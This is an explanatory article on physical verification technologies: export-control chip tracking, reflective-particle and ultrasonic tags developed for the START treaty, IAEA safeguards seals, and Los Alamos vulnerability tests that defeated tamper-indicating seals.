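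*TEE Anchor* proposes having an organisation vouch for the machines it holds. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that sets standards for data-centre equipment, describes a related arrangement in which the data-centre operator issues its own identity certificate for each device. A verifier can then rely on the operator's certificates instead of the manufacturer's, which limits the damage if someone compromises the manufacturer's system.

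These schemes suit a customer who trusts the operator. In the alleged Super Micro fraud, the operator was a suspect, and Company-1 would presumably have vouched for every server in its warehouse. For export enforcement, an independent inspector would have to make the list herself. She would enrol the GPUs by visiting the site and collecting a signed answer from each one while she could see which machine was producing it. Timing the GPUs' answers between visits would reveal a later long-distance move, unless the owner had extracted the key.

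### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make some check of this kind compulsory. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would also require chipmakers to pass on credible information about diversion and the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026.

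Its supporters have been trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Senate's version included it by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to include it in the final package. Her sources described the changes to the text as minimal. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

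In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Fleet Intelligence suggests that estimating a cooperative customer's location is feasible, but it is weaker evidence about a customer who is trying to deceive.

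The bill doesn't require attestation or timed answers. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which lets the mechanism be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure and gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted, but only as far as is practicable with techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. The options include location signals from the chip, a company's own statement and periodic audits at the buyer's site.

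Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for them. The alleged preparations in the Super Micro case support this objection.

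## Reflective-particle tags for the START missile treaty

A signing key identifies a chip only as long as nobody copies it. In the late 1980s, American weapons laboratories worked on an identifier that contained no secret to steal. It was a patch of clear plastic full of reflective flakes, painted onto a missile. The United States was then negotiating the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) with the Soviet Union. START would limit the number of long-range missiles without banning them, so inspectors would need a way to tell permitted missiles from extra ones.

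Fuller (2006), who managed part of the work for the US Department of Energy in the early 1990s, lists the assumptions behind it in *US START TID Development Program*. The treaty partner would have an unlimited budget and know fully how the tag worked, and inspectors would be absent most of the time. The tag had to survive under these conditions for years on a missile's first-stage rocket motor. Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, estimates that for some systems an adversary might pay several million dollars to duplicate a single tag.

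### The tag and its reader

The reflective-particle tag came from Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons. It consists of flakes of hematite, a shiny iron ore, in a clear adhesive. The inspector prepares a small area of the missile, daubs on the mixture, hardens it with an ultraviolet lamp and adds a protective coat. Merkle, Horak and colleagues report in *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* that the flakes made up 72% of the mixture by weight. The flakes in a replacement batch averaged 0.18 millimetres in diameter.

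Each flake has flat facets that act as tiny mirrors. When the adhesive sets, it fixes the flakes in random positions and at random tilts. A facet reflects light from a lamp into the camera only if it has the right tilt, so most facets stay dark and the rest appear as bright points. A lamp in another position lights up a different set of facets.

The START reader took 20 images, each with a lamp at a different angle. Sandia's later reader uses four lamps and docks to a frame around the tag so that it returns to the same position each time. The pattern changes significantly if the reader is much more than a millimetre out of place.

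The first set of images serves as the enrolment. Hill, Dreasei and colleagues (1994), in *Tagging RDT&E*, explain how the START software compared it with a later set. Their company, BDM, tested tags for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body responsible for treaty-verification technology. For each lamp, the software lined up the old and new images and kept only the brightest 1% of the pixels, which removed the background. It then calculated a score:

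score = 100 × Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ*aᵢ*² × Σ*bᵢ*²)

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the brightness of pixel *i* in the old and new images. Identical images score 100, and images with no bright pixels in common score 0. If both images have the same number of equally bright spots and half of them coincide, the score is 50. A stronger lamp doesn't change the score, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. The inspector accepted the tag if the median of the 20 scores reached a threshold.

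After readings in the autumn of 1991, BDM chose a threshold of 20.6 to meet a requirement that the probability of each kind of error be no more than one in a million.

| Threshold | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10⁻²² |
| 41.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |

A false acceptance rate of 10⁻²² is too low to observe in any test, so it was calculated by assuming the shape of the distribution far from any measured score. It also doesn't cover deliberate forgeries. At a threshold of 20.6, a copy needs to get only about a fifth of the bright spots right, in about half of the images. The higher threshold would roughly double that fraction, but an inspector could expect to reject one in a thousand genuine tags. BDM may have preferred the lower threshold because falsely accusing a country of cheating on a nuclear treaty is serious. The inspector also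 had a video microscope to look for signs of forgery or tampering.

### Why the tag is hard to copy or lift

Don Bauder, who began the work at Sandia, believed that anyone with the same technology could duplicate a pattern made to a design. Tolk gives the example of counterfeit credit-card holograms. Bauder thought the same was true of any surface feature and any flat pattern, however complicated. He thought a random pattern in more than two dimensions would be the hardest to copy.

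A photograph of the tag could reproduce every bright spot from one image, but it would show the same spots whichever lamp was on, while the real tag's spots change with the lamp. A convincing copy needs thousands of reflectors, each in the right place and at the right tilt. *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the docked reader can locate a flake to within about 7 micrometres and measure its tilt to within 1.7 degrees. Later optical fingerprints, which use a laser and a token that scatters its light, are hard to copy for a similar reason.

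Tolk wrote in 1992 that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed reflective-particle tag. He worked at Sandia, the laboratory that had invented the tag, and his statement covers only the techniques of the time. Smartt and colleagues, also at Sandia, warn that one technical advance by an adversary could make such equipment obsolete.

To prevent transfer, the adhesive has to grip the missile so well that the tag breaks into small pieces when someone tries to peel it off, which destroys the pattern. When BDM pulled tags straight off their surfaces, the tags tended to break up well before they came away. This is good evidence about pulling, but not about other ways of removing a tag. The surface matters too. When Merkle and colleagues tested a newer epoxy version in the cold, the paint on a steel sample failed before the tag did. Tolk considered identifiers that are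 part of the object itself the most secure against transfer.

### How well the readers performed

BDM held a week-long trial in Albuquerque in November 1990. Operational staff made tags on samples of missile material and read them on mock-ups in sunlight, indoors, in darkness and in the cold. The predicted false acceptance rate was 2 × 10⁻⁸, but the false rejection rate was high, especially in extreme cold. Scores were generally lower when staff read a tag with a different reader from the one used to enroll it. At −29 °C the batteries went flat before the equipment had warmed up, and the planners decided the host would have to supply electricity. In separate tests, salt fog and fungus corroded steel and aluminium around the tags and lowered the scores by more than 15 points.

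Sandia later replaced the comparison software with programs that look for small distinctive features in the two images and calculate the share that match. Gonzales, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, compared one image of each of 244 tags with a database of 4,932 images. Smartt and colleagues tried a handheld reader that works from 10 centimetres away.

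| | Gonzales and colleagues | Smartt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tags | 244 | 2 |
| Match, same tag and lamp | 3.28% to 55.42%, mean 45.47% | 7.93% to 35.62% |
| Match, different tags | at most 0.46% | below 0.04% |
| Threshold | any value between 0.46% and 3.28% gives no errors | 5%, which they call arbitrary |

Gonzales and colleagues found that images of one tag under two different lamps matched no better than images of two different tags. A forger who reproduced the pattern for one lamp would therefore have made little progress towards reproducing the pattern for another.

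The perfect separation is limited evidence of reliability, because only 1,005 comparisons were between images that should have matched. Even if all of these were independent, zero errors would show only that the false rejection rate was probably below about 0.3%, which is still far above one in a million. The researchers also identified the range of error-free thresholds after seeing the results. The lowest-scoring genuine matches came from out-of-focus images, so a better camera might widen the gap.

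The software could not detect changes to a small part of a tag, because a tag with a cut and repaired corner could still match well everywhere else. Gonzales and colleagues proposed finding such changes by subtracting one aligned image from the other, but had not yet built this step.

Merkle and colleagues ran 1,543 trials of an automated reader on three tags. The reader verified the tag in every trial that ran to completion, but 14% of the trials failed, mostly because the program could not read the printed label.

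*Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*, by Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, describes a handheld reader designed for hosts who might not let an inspector's equipment touch a weapon. Because a hand is less steady than a frame, the reader accepts light from a wider range of angles. It measures a flake's tilt only to within about 6 degrees, which gives a forger more room for error. The designers compensated with a sharper camera, which locates each flake to within about 3 micrometres and records more detail of its shape. They estimate that the handheld system is about three times as secure as the docked one, but they call the comparison very rough, and it leaves out how hard a tag is to copy in practice.

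### Laboratory against laboratory

In 1988 or 1989, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear warheads, defeated the first version of Sandia's tag on behalf of the Pentagon's Joint Staff. Fuller writes that Livermore did this "on the sly". He does not describe the method, and he notes that much of the work on defeats was secret.

The embarrassment probably helped to bring in money. The Department of Energy set up a group of seven laboratories, which began by concluding that no commercial device was secure enough. The group usually chose one laboratory to develop an idea and another to act as the red team. Livermore attacked Sandia's improved particle tag, and Argonne National Laboratory attacked an ultrasonic tag from Pacific Northwest Laboratories. The programme cost about $30 million over six years.

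A rival laboratory makes a good red team because it has both the skill and the motive to find flaws. Livermore had a competing design while it was testing Sandia's. Rivalry can also produce objections that matter little in practice, and Fuller mentions "red-herring attacks" during the programme. He says one purpose of the joint group was "civility".

A Pentagon-led interagency committee accepted two designs in 1991–92, the improved particle tag and the ultrasonic tag. The committee's acceptance is better evidence of security than the designers' own claims, but outsiders cannot check how hard the red teams tried or what they found.

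### The ultrasonic intrinsic tag

The ultrasonic tag identifies a missile by the internal structure of its motor case, so nothing has to be attached. Many rocket motors have a case made of glass, carbon or Kevlar fibres set in epoxy. The boundaries between materials inside the case are irregular, and each one reflects some sound. A scanner pressed against the case sends in ultrasonic pulses and records the echoes. Echoes from deeper in the case take longer to return, so the software can select a layer below the surface and make an image of it. At a later inspection, the software compares a new image of the same spot with the enrolled one.

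Sanding or repainting the surface would not give another missile the same internal pattern. To transfer the tag, someone would have to cut out part of the motor case. Fuller concluded that features buried in an object, or spread throughout it, were among the most secure identifiers.

BDM tested a laboratory prototype between June and September 1991. Different samples gave distinct patterns, and the chance of confusing two of them was very low. But the scanner had to return to almost exactly the same position, particularly on fibreglass, and it rejected genuine samples more often than BDM wanted. Nobody knew whether the pattern would stay the same as a motor aged.

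Fuller recalls that the Pentagon prepared both accepted designs for deployment. This is plausible for the particle tag, since ten sets of equipment existed, but doubtful for the ultrasonic tag. Hill and colleagues report that the ultrasonic tag's developers recommended putting it into storage after the tests, and that the Defense Nuclear Agency then dropped plans for a version fit for field use. Their account dates from 1994 and gives the sequence of decisions, so it is probably more reliable on this point.

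### The rival designs

Three of the alternatives gave inconsistent readings, and several others were not far enough developed for a full test.

| Design | What identified the object | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Star seal | Light leaking between optical fibres | Withdrawn in June 1991 for more development |
| Python seal | Reflective particles and randomly cut fibres | Development continued; it led to the Cobra seal |
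| Acoustic resonance | The frequencies at which a whole missile vibrates | Showed promise on Minuteman missiles, but readings were not repeatable enough |
| Nonlinear junction tag | The response of a group of diodes to microwaves | Readings changed too much with temperature |
| Microvideography | Microscopic detail of a printed label | Relied on an inspector's judgement of two images |
| Electronic identifier | An encrypted number in a chip with a tamper sensor | Designed but not in production when BDM reviewed it |
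| Tamper tape | Reflective particles in an adhesive tape | Worked less consistently in the cold; development continued |

### Why the missiles carried the host's own numbers

On 18 April 1991 the office of the Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered that development of the particle tag stop. BDM and Sandia were still correcting the faults found in the November trial, and they finished two of the ten sets. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START on 31 July.

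Under the treaty, each side marked its own missiles with unique numbers, which the other side's inspectors had the right to read. Such a number offers little protection against counterfeiting, because the host can put the same one on two missiles. An inspector would notice only if she saw both missiles, or saw one of them in a place the records ruled out. The host would have to keep the two missiles apart and its paperwork consistent for as long as the treaty lasted, which is inconvenient but much easier than copying the thousands of flakes in a reflective-particle tag.

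Fuller sat on the committee that judged the tags, but he says he did not know the government's final strategy. He suggests that one or both governments found the accepted designs too complicated or too intrusive, or that Washington made the decision out of political expediency.

Complexity alone seems a weak explanation for why the Pentagon cancelled the tag when it did. The equipment filled several heavy cases, needed the host's electricity and was unreliable in the cold, a drawback at Soviet missile bases. But most of these problems looked fixable, and BDM later estimated that about six more months of work would have made all ten sets ready.

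The evidence for intrusiveness is better. In 1990 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured the Star seal partly because, unlike the particle tag, it did not have to be stuck to the missile. Since the treaty bound both sides, American officers also had to consider what Soviet inspectors might attach to American missiles. Fuller recalls that policymakers watched closely for effects on the weapons and for intelligence that an inspection might reveal. Fetter and Garwin had proposed tags for the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, but in August 1991 BDM similarly judged that tagging a large share of the equipment in active units was impractical and probably impossible to negotiate.

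Political expediency is harder to assess. The order came three and a half months before the signing, which fits a wish to remove a difficult subject from the negotiations, but fits a decision based on intrusiveness equally well. None of the explanations requires the improved tag to have failed a security test, and Fuller reports no such failure.

### The Buddy Tag

In the early 1990s Sandia also designed the Buddy Tag, a battery-powered box that would never touch the missile. The host would receive one for each permitted weapon and keep it near that weapon. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, revived the idea for nuclear warheads, whose owners are even less willing to let a foreign inspector attach a tag.

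An inspection would go as follows:

1. The inspectors name a site at short notice, and the host stops warheads and tags from entering or leaving.
2. The host switches on the tags already there. A motion sensor in each one starts to record whether anyone moves it.
3. The inspectors arrive, check that the tags are genuine and confirm that none has moved.
4. They count the warheads from a distance and compare the number with the number of tags.

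If there are 12 warheads and 11 tags, the host has broken the rules. It cannot bring in a spare tag from another base without setting off the motion sensor. If a state hides all its extra warheads at one of its ten storage sites, an inspection of a randomly chosen site has a 10% chance of finding the shortage of tags, and ten inspections have about a 65% chance. Inspectors cannot use the tags to detect extra warheads at a secret site they never visit.

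The method does not link a tag to a particular warhead. The host can pair any tag with any weapon, which helps it conceal how individual warheads move between bases. Fetter and Garwin had required that nobody be able to move a tag from one weapon to another undetected. DeLand and colleagues deliberately relax this condition and allow such transfers as long as the totals agree.

The count also can't reveal mock-ups, an objection critics have raised repeatedly. DeLand and colleagues reply that real warheads hidden elsewhere would have no tags, so finding one anywhere would prove a violation. But someone would still have to find it, and finding hidden weapons was already the hardest part of the problem.

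Some reviewers asked whether the boxes add anything to a written declaration. If a host declares 12 warheads at a site and the inspector counts 12, the inspector has confirmed the declaration for that site but learned little about the national total. The limited supply of tags links the site count to the national total, because a tag on display at one site cannot be at another at the same time. The method could work without site-by-site declarations if a host wanted to keep its deployments secret.

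The motion sensor has to detect slow, careful movement without reacting to a passing lorry. The 2017 design was supposed to report movements of more than a metre and ignore those below 75 centimetres, limits that the team describes as somewhat arbitrary. The sensor in the prototype cost several thousand dollars. One reviewer suggested using a satellite-navigation receiver costing less than $20, since two bases are usually many kilometres apart. But a receiver may get no signal inside a bunker, and a host could feed it a false one.

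The box also needs protection, because a host who could copy it or disable its sensor could hide any number of warheads. The team planned to identify each box with a reflective-particle tag and put the electronics in a tamper-indicating enclosure. The inspector can handle the box freely, which she could not do with a warhead. To guard against mock-ups, DeLand and colleagues suggest seals that would show whether anyone had opened a warhead's container between visits. These seals would interfere somewhat with the host's work, which the Buddy Tag was meant to avoid.

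## Fiber-optic and metal seals in nuclear safeguards

Sealed containers, which DeLand and colleagues suggested as a guard against mock-up warheads, have long been used for civilian nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert this material to weapons, and these checks are called safeguards. In June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

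An inspector seals a container after measuring its contents so that she does not have to repeat the measurement at every visit. If the seal is intact when she returns, she can assume that the contents are the ones she measured. Most of the IAEA's seals are *passive*, meaning they need no power of their own. *Active* seals contain electronics and usually a battery. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) reports that around 2006 the IAEA used some 30,000 passive seals a year, 2,000 active ones and a few hundred for special purposes. Many of the passive ones were adhesive seals, which the IAEA uses for jobs of 24 hours or less.

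### The metal cap seal

For half a century the IAEA's standard seal was a copper and brass capsule no larger than a coin. Sandia dates its first use to 1966 and describes it as a modified US tax authority seal. A photograph published by the IAEA (2022) shows an inspector attaching a seal to a valve at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York, in August 1967.

The seal works as follows:

1. Before issuing a seal, staff photograph the inside of its cap, where random scratches and smears of solder make each one different.
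2. The inspector threads a wire through the container's hasp (the hinged strap that holds the lid shut) and through the base of the seal. She then snaps the cap onto the base, which traps the ends of the wire.
3. At a later visit she checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire, and takes the seal and wire to Vienna.
4. Staff there open the seal and compare the marks with the photograph.

The scratches are the tag, and the wire and cap are the seal. Anyone who forces the cap off has to make a new one with the same marks to hide the tampering, but the marks aren't visible while the seal is closed.

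The wire has no such marks, so someone can cut and rejoin it without disturbing the cap. The 2011 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes a planned remedy, a probe that induces small electric currents in the wire to find a break. The IAEA expected to deploy it in 2012, but Sandia still listed it as under investigation in 2013.

The seal is cheap, and inspectors can attach it quickly, which limits their exposure to radiation. Checking it afterwards is laborious because staff compare the marks by eye, and in 2011 they were checking about 20,000 seals a year.

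Taking the seals to Vienna for examination also delays the result. IAEA inspectors replace each seal when they remove it, before headquarters has examined the old one. If the examination reveals tampering, someone could have opened the container at any time since an inspector attached the old seal, perhaps years earlier. The new seal may therefore be on a container that is already missing material.

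### The field-verifiable successor

More than forty years after introducing the metal seal, the IAEA asked for ideas for a passive seal that an inspector could authenticate on site without breaking it. Sandia tried ceramic and glass seal bodies. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) describe the IAEA's own project as a balance between cost, security and ease of use in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*. They say replacing the old seal was a challenge in itself because it was so much a part of safeguards culture.

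The IAEA chose the Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS), which is made of aluminium and polycarbonate. It can be attached without tools and needs no battery or maintenance. Each seal has a unique pattern etched into its surface. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the reader has a special lens and light and takes three reference photographs. The inspector enrols the seal and records its location when she attaches it, then checks it against the photographs on her next visit.

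The IAEA showed the FVPS at its safeguards symposium in November 2022 and planned to expand its use from 2023. In August 2025 it reported that the new seal was still "gradually" replacing the metal one, but did not give the number in use. The changeover is large, since the IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021, when its total for IAEA seals of all kinds was 27,900.

An immediate result lets the inspector question the staff and measure the contents again before she leaves. But she has to carry the reader and its software into a building that the host controls. With the metal seal, the comparison takes place in a laboratory that the host never enters. The FVPS reduces the need to send seals to Vienna, but headquarters could still have some sent there and take them apart to check the readers.

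### Cobra, Python and Star

The IAEA already had a passive seal that inspectors could verify in the field, the Cobra seal, which replaces the wire with a loop of many thin plastic optical fibres. The inspector passes the loop through the hasp, puts both ends into a plastic body and closes it. As the body closes, a blade cuts whichever fibres are in its way.

She then shines light into the fibre ends. The uncut fibres carry it round the loop and the cut ones block some or all of it, which produces a pattern of bright and dark dots. A camera records this pattern as the enrolment. At the next visit, she takes another picture and compares the two.

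If a bundle has 64 fibres and the blade cuts exactly half, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible patterns of cut fibres. The real variety is smaller because a blade that cuts one fibre is likely to cut its neighbours too, but an accidental match would still be very unlikely. Each closure of the seal also creates a new pattern, so a thief who cuts the loop and fits another Cobra from the same box will get a different one, as would the manufacturer of both seals.

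The 1984 patent *Fiber optic security system including a fiber optic seal* criticises the fibre seals that preceded Cobra because comparing the fibre ends took a long time and usually required a microscope, and a slight misalignment caused errors. It also warns that a forger could put an imitation of the pattern in front of the inspector's viewer. Cobra's reader helps with alignment by holding the seal in a fixed position. The fifth version, Cobra V, has reflective particles moulded into its body, so the picture shows their reflections as well as the fibres, and a forger has to imitate both patterns.

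Cobra costs more than the metal seal, takes longer to attach and is sensitive to radiation. Sandia put the IAEA's use at about 1,200 Cobra seals a year, compared with 18,000 metal seals.

According to Fuller, Cobra grew out of Python, a START programme seal that Sandia designed and the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory attacked as the red team. Cobra V again used particles, as Python had.

Optical fibre normally keeps light inside, but in the bundle used for Livermore's Star seal, some light leaked at random from each fibre into its neighbours. Light sent into a few fibres would therefore come out of many, in a pattern specific to that bundle. If the leakage occurs along the whole loop, cutting and repairing it anywhere should change the pattern, whereas Cobra's pattern comes from cuts made in one place. The leakage could also make Star harder to read consistently, because bending a fibre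 changes how much light it leaks.

Alldredge, Hill and colleagues (1994), in the second volume of *Tagging RDT&E*, report that polycarbonate blocks for the body of a START loop seal cracked at the corners after treatment with a bonding agent, some under no load. An inspector could easily mistake such a crack for tampering. The team removed the moulding stress by baking the parts for two hours at about 136 °C. Baking them at a temperature 5 °C lower left significant stress in the corners.

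### The electronic optical seal

Unlike these passive seals, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) records when someone opened it. It sends a pulse of laser light through a fibre loop about eight times a second. If a pulse fails to arrive, the seal stores the date and time, and when the loop closes again, it stores how long the opening lasted.

Inspectors can check whether an opening was legitimate by comparing the seal's record with the operator's account of when staff entered the container, or with pictures from a camera that the seal triggers. The EOSS is reusable, so it suits stores that staff have to enter often. Its loop can be more than a kilometre long, and an inspector can read up to 32 seals through one connection.

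The IAEA stated in 2011 that nobody knew how to splice the fibre of an active seal in the gap between two pulses. The light-carrying fibre is only 9 micrometres wide, and the gap lasts an eighth of a second. But Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging* reports an objection from a researcher named Humble that a thief could feed the detector a copy of the light instead of splicing the fibre. The 1984 patent describes one defence, sending a random series of pulses and checking that the same series comes out. A recorded copy would then fail, and the thief would have to reproduce each pulse as it arrived.

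Humble proposed preventing even that with a light source whose quantum state an intruder cannot copy without disturbing it. *Fiber-Optic Quantum Seal for Safeguards* (Urayama, Brif and colleagues, 2022) reports work on such a seal at Sandia.

The EOSS uses secret keys to encrypt its data and prove that the data came from the right seal. Switches and a foil of fine wires line the housing, and if someone opens or drills it, the seal erases the keys. A separate emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, holds enough power to erase them.

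Erasing the keys addresses a criticism that Johnston and colleagues made of most seals. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, which gives the thief time to hide the evidence or replace the seal with a copy. They recommended that a seal instead store "anti-evidence", a secret that shows no tampering has happened yet, and destroy it at the first opening.

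Their prototype, the Time Trap, cost less than $8 in parts. When the container is opened, the device displays the time and a code for that minute, and erases the codes for all later minutes. An inspector who opens the container at ten o'clock on Tuesday should see that time and the right code. If a thief opened it on Sunday, he can replace the device, but he doesn't know what code the replacement should show on Tuesday.

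The EOSS follows this principle only in part. Opening the housing destroys the keys, but opening the loop adds an entry to a memory, which the housing must protect until the inspector reads it.

Sandia says the EOSS uses triple DES, an older cipher in which both sides hold the same secret key. Anyone who can verify a record with that key could also forge one, which is awkward when two inspectorates share a seal. In 1998 the IAEA had asked for a public-key system if possible, which would let each inspectorate check records without being able to forge them.

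That is presumably the purpose of the EOSS's successor, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS), since asymmetric cryptography is another name for public-key cryptography. By mid-2025 the IAEA had installed the seal in eight facilities in four states. The agency completed the design of a wireless version in 2024.

### Passive and active seals compared

| | Metal cap seal | FVPS and Cobra | EOSS |
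|---|---|---|---|
| Battery life | no battery | no battery | 2 years (IAEA) or 3 years (Sandia) |
| When the IAEA learns of tampering | after the seal reaches Vienna | at the next visit | at the next visit, or sooner over a remote link |
| What it learns | someone opened it since it was attached | someone opened it since it was attached | date, time and duration |
| What it has to trust | stored photograph, wire, journey to Vienna | stored photographs, reader | keys, clock, housing, software, reader |

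Replacing batteries is a continuing expense. A thousand seals with two-year batteries need about 500 battery changes a year, some in places where radiation limits how long a person can stay. The EOSS's predecessor, VACOSS, lasted only 18 months and could store only ten events. Sandia's wireless seal, the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array, runs for four to five years on one battery, and an EOSS can run indefinitely on external power.

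A remote link matters most when inspectors cannot get in. The IAEA credits remote data collection and its unattended equipment with helping it keep track of nuclear material in Ukraine during the war. In Iran, the IAEA (2026) stopped all field verification in February 2026. Until an inspector returned, the IAEA would not know whether a passive seal on a container there was still intact. An active seal could keep reporting, but only while the host country left its communications connected.

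The IAEA reported in 2025 that its electronic seals had exceeded 99.9% availability, which means fewer than one failure in a thousand uses. This is good evidence that the electronics work but little evidence that the seals are secure, because a seal that a thief had defeated without leaving a trace would count as working.

### The container and the hasp

A seal shows only whether someone opened the fastening it is attached to. A thief who can take the hinges off a cabinet door doesn't need to touch the seal on the hasp. The IAEA's handbook therefore treats the container, the wire or other fastening, and the seal as one system, and requires inspectors to examine all three.

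Sandia considers the container as important as the seal and wrote in 2013 that containers still got too little attention. The IAEA has an approved design for the cabinets that hold its own instruments, but facilities choose the casks and drums for nuclear material, so inspectors have to judge containers they neither designed nor own.

One solution is to treat the container's surface as a tag. The IAEA's laser mapping system scans part of the surface and maps its cracks, pits, corrosion and dents in three dimensions. A later scan can show that someone has cut and rewelded the metal in the scanned area. Inspectors used the system on spent-fuel casks in Canada in 2024, and by mid-2025 it was also available at a storage facility in Romania where the IAEA had been testing it.

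For underwater containers, the IAEA can replace one of the lid's own bolts with an ultrasonic sealing bolt, so the lid needs no hasp. The bolt contains randomly arranged metal discs, which an inspector reads with pulses of sound, much as she would have read the ultrasonic missile tag. Trying to remove the bolt breaks a brittle part but leaves the discs readable, so she can tell a broken genuine bolt from a substitute. The bolts are insensitive to radiation and can last for decades.

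Where many casks stand together, a laser curtain can detect anyone entering the area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask. By the end of 2024 the IAEA had installed curtains at five facilities in four states and finished a field trial at a spent-fuel store in Germany. A curtain depends on its power supply, and someone has to account for every legitimate entry.

### Who closes the seal

Someone other than the inspector may attach the seal. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) considers Sweden's planned underground repository for spent fuel, where staff would seal and unseal transport casks almost every day for decades. Sending an IAEA inspector each time would be a heavy burden.

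The IAEA already lets a facility's staff attach an EOSS, provided an inspector verifies it before anyone removes it. Johnston and colleagues warn that few seals, if any, were designed to guard against an installer who may be cheating. Such an installer could leave the seal not fully closed or secretly swap it, even while an inspector watches. They suggest anti-evidence seals, surprise inspections and rules that let the inspector keep the used parts.

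IAEA staff also have to be trustworthy, especially when they carry the evidence to Vienna. In 2005 Johnston and colleagues criticised the IAEA for doing few or no background checks on its inspectors or the employees who process their results.

### What outside tests found

According to the IAEA's handbook, an independent body assesses every sealing system the agency authorises. The most prominent published criticism comes from Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos, who examined at least 20 seals then in nuclear use somewhere in the world. They defeated all of them quickly, with simple tools that almost anyone could get, and found that electronic seals were often easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones.

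This is a serious result, but the tested seals are not named, so it is unclear how many were the IAEA's or whether the EOSS was among them. The tests also came long before the FVPS and the AUAS. The finding about electronic seals still matters for the IAEA's plans, because even a detailed, authenticated record is only as reliable as the sensor that supplies its data.

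## The Los Alamos seal tests and the New Jersey voting machines

The physicist Roger Johnston began leading the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1992. By 2006 the team had studied 244 seals in detail, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards. It defeated all 244, most within a minute or two. In 2009 Johnston repeated some of this work in a New Jersey courtroom, where a judge had to decide whether seals could protect the state's voting machines.

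### How the team tested a seal

Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, count a seal as defeated if someone gets into whatever it protects without leaving evidence that the seal's inspection procedure can detect. Just cutting the seal off doesn't count, because an inspector will notice that it is missing. The attacker has to put the original back or fit a convincing replacement.

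The team used only tools and supplies that the public can buy or have made in an ordinary machine shop. According to Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, its members included physicists, technicians, students, an artist, an industrial psychologist and a former car-body repairman. They found out how people actually used a seal, then held sessions in which nobody could criticise an idea, however absurd. They chose which attacks to develop only afterwards. The published attack times are for one well-practised person working alone and do not include time spent practising.

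The seals included both commercial and government designs, most of them widely used, but they were not a random sample. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997) reports that government agencies and private companies paid for the work.

Whether an attack defeats a seal depends on the inspection, so the team also graded attacks by how thorough an inspection they would survive. A type 1 attack fools an inspector who follows the usual procedure. A type 2 attack survives an unusually careful look at the outside of the seal, and a type 3 attack also survives a careful look inside it. A type 4 attack would survive examination by a forensic laboratory. Johnston and Garcia put about 15% of 289 attacks in type 4 because they knew of no technique that would expose them, but they concede that they could not prove it.

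### Times, costs and prices

The first study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 passive seals. The second added 15, for a total of 94, three of them electronic. The team defeated every seal. Its 132 attacks on them took between three seconds and 125 minutes each.

Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco reported the same outcome for 198 seals in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002). Johnston and colleagues published figures for 213 seals in 2005, and Johnston, Warner and colleagues published figures for 244 in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* in 2006. The samples appear to be cumulative, so the totals should not be added.

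| | 94 seals | 213 seals | 244 seals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks demonstrated | 132 | 307 | 393 |
| Mean time to defeat a seal | 4.3 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Mean cost of tools and supplies | $56 | $144 | $78 |
| Extra time for each extra dollar of price | under 1 second | 1.6 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The 4.3-minute figure is an average over all 132 attacks, while the 1.4-minute figure counts only the fastest attack on each seal, so the drop doesn't show that seals were getting worse. A few slow attacks also raise the means. Half of the 244 seals could be defeated in 43 seconds or less, and the median cost of the tools was $5. The team took a median of 12 minutes to think of the successful attack, though becoming good at it often took much longer.

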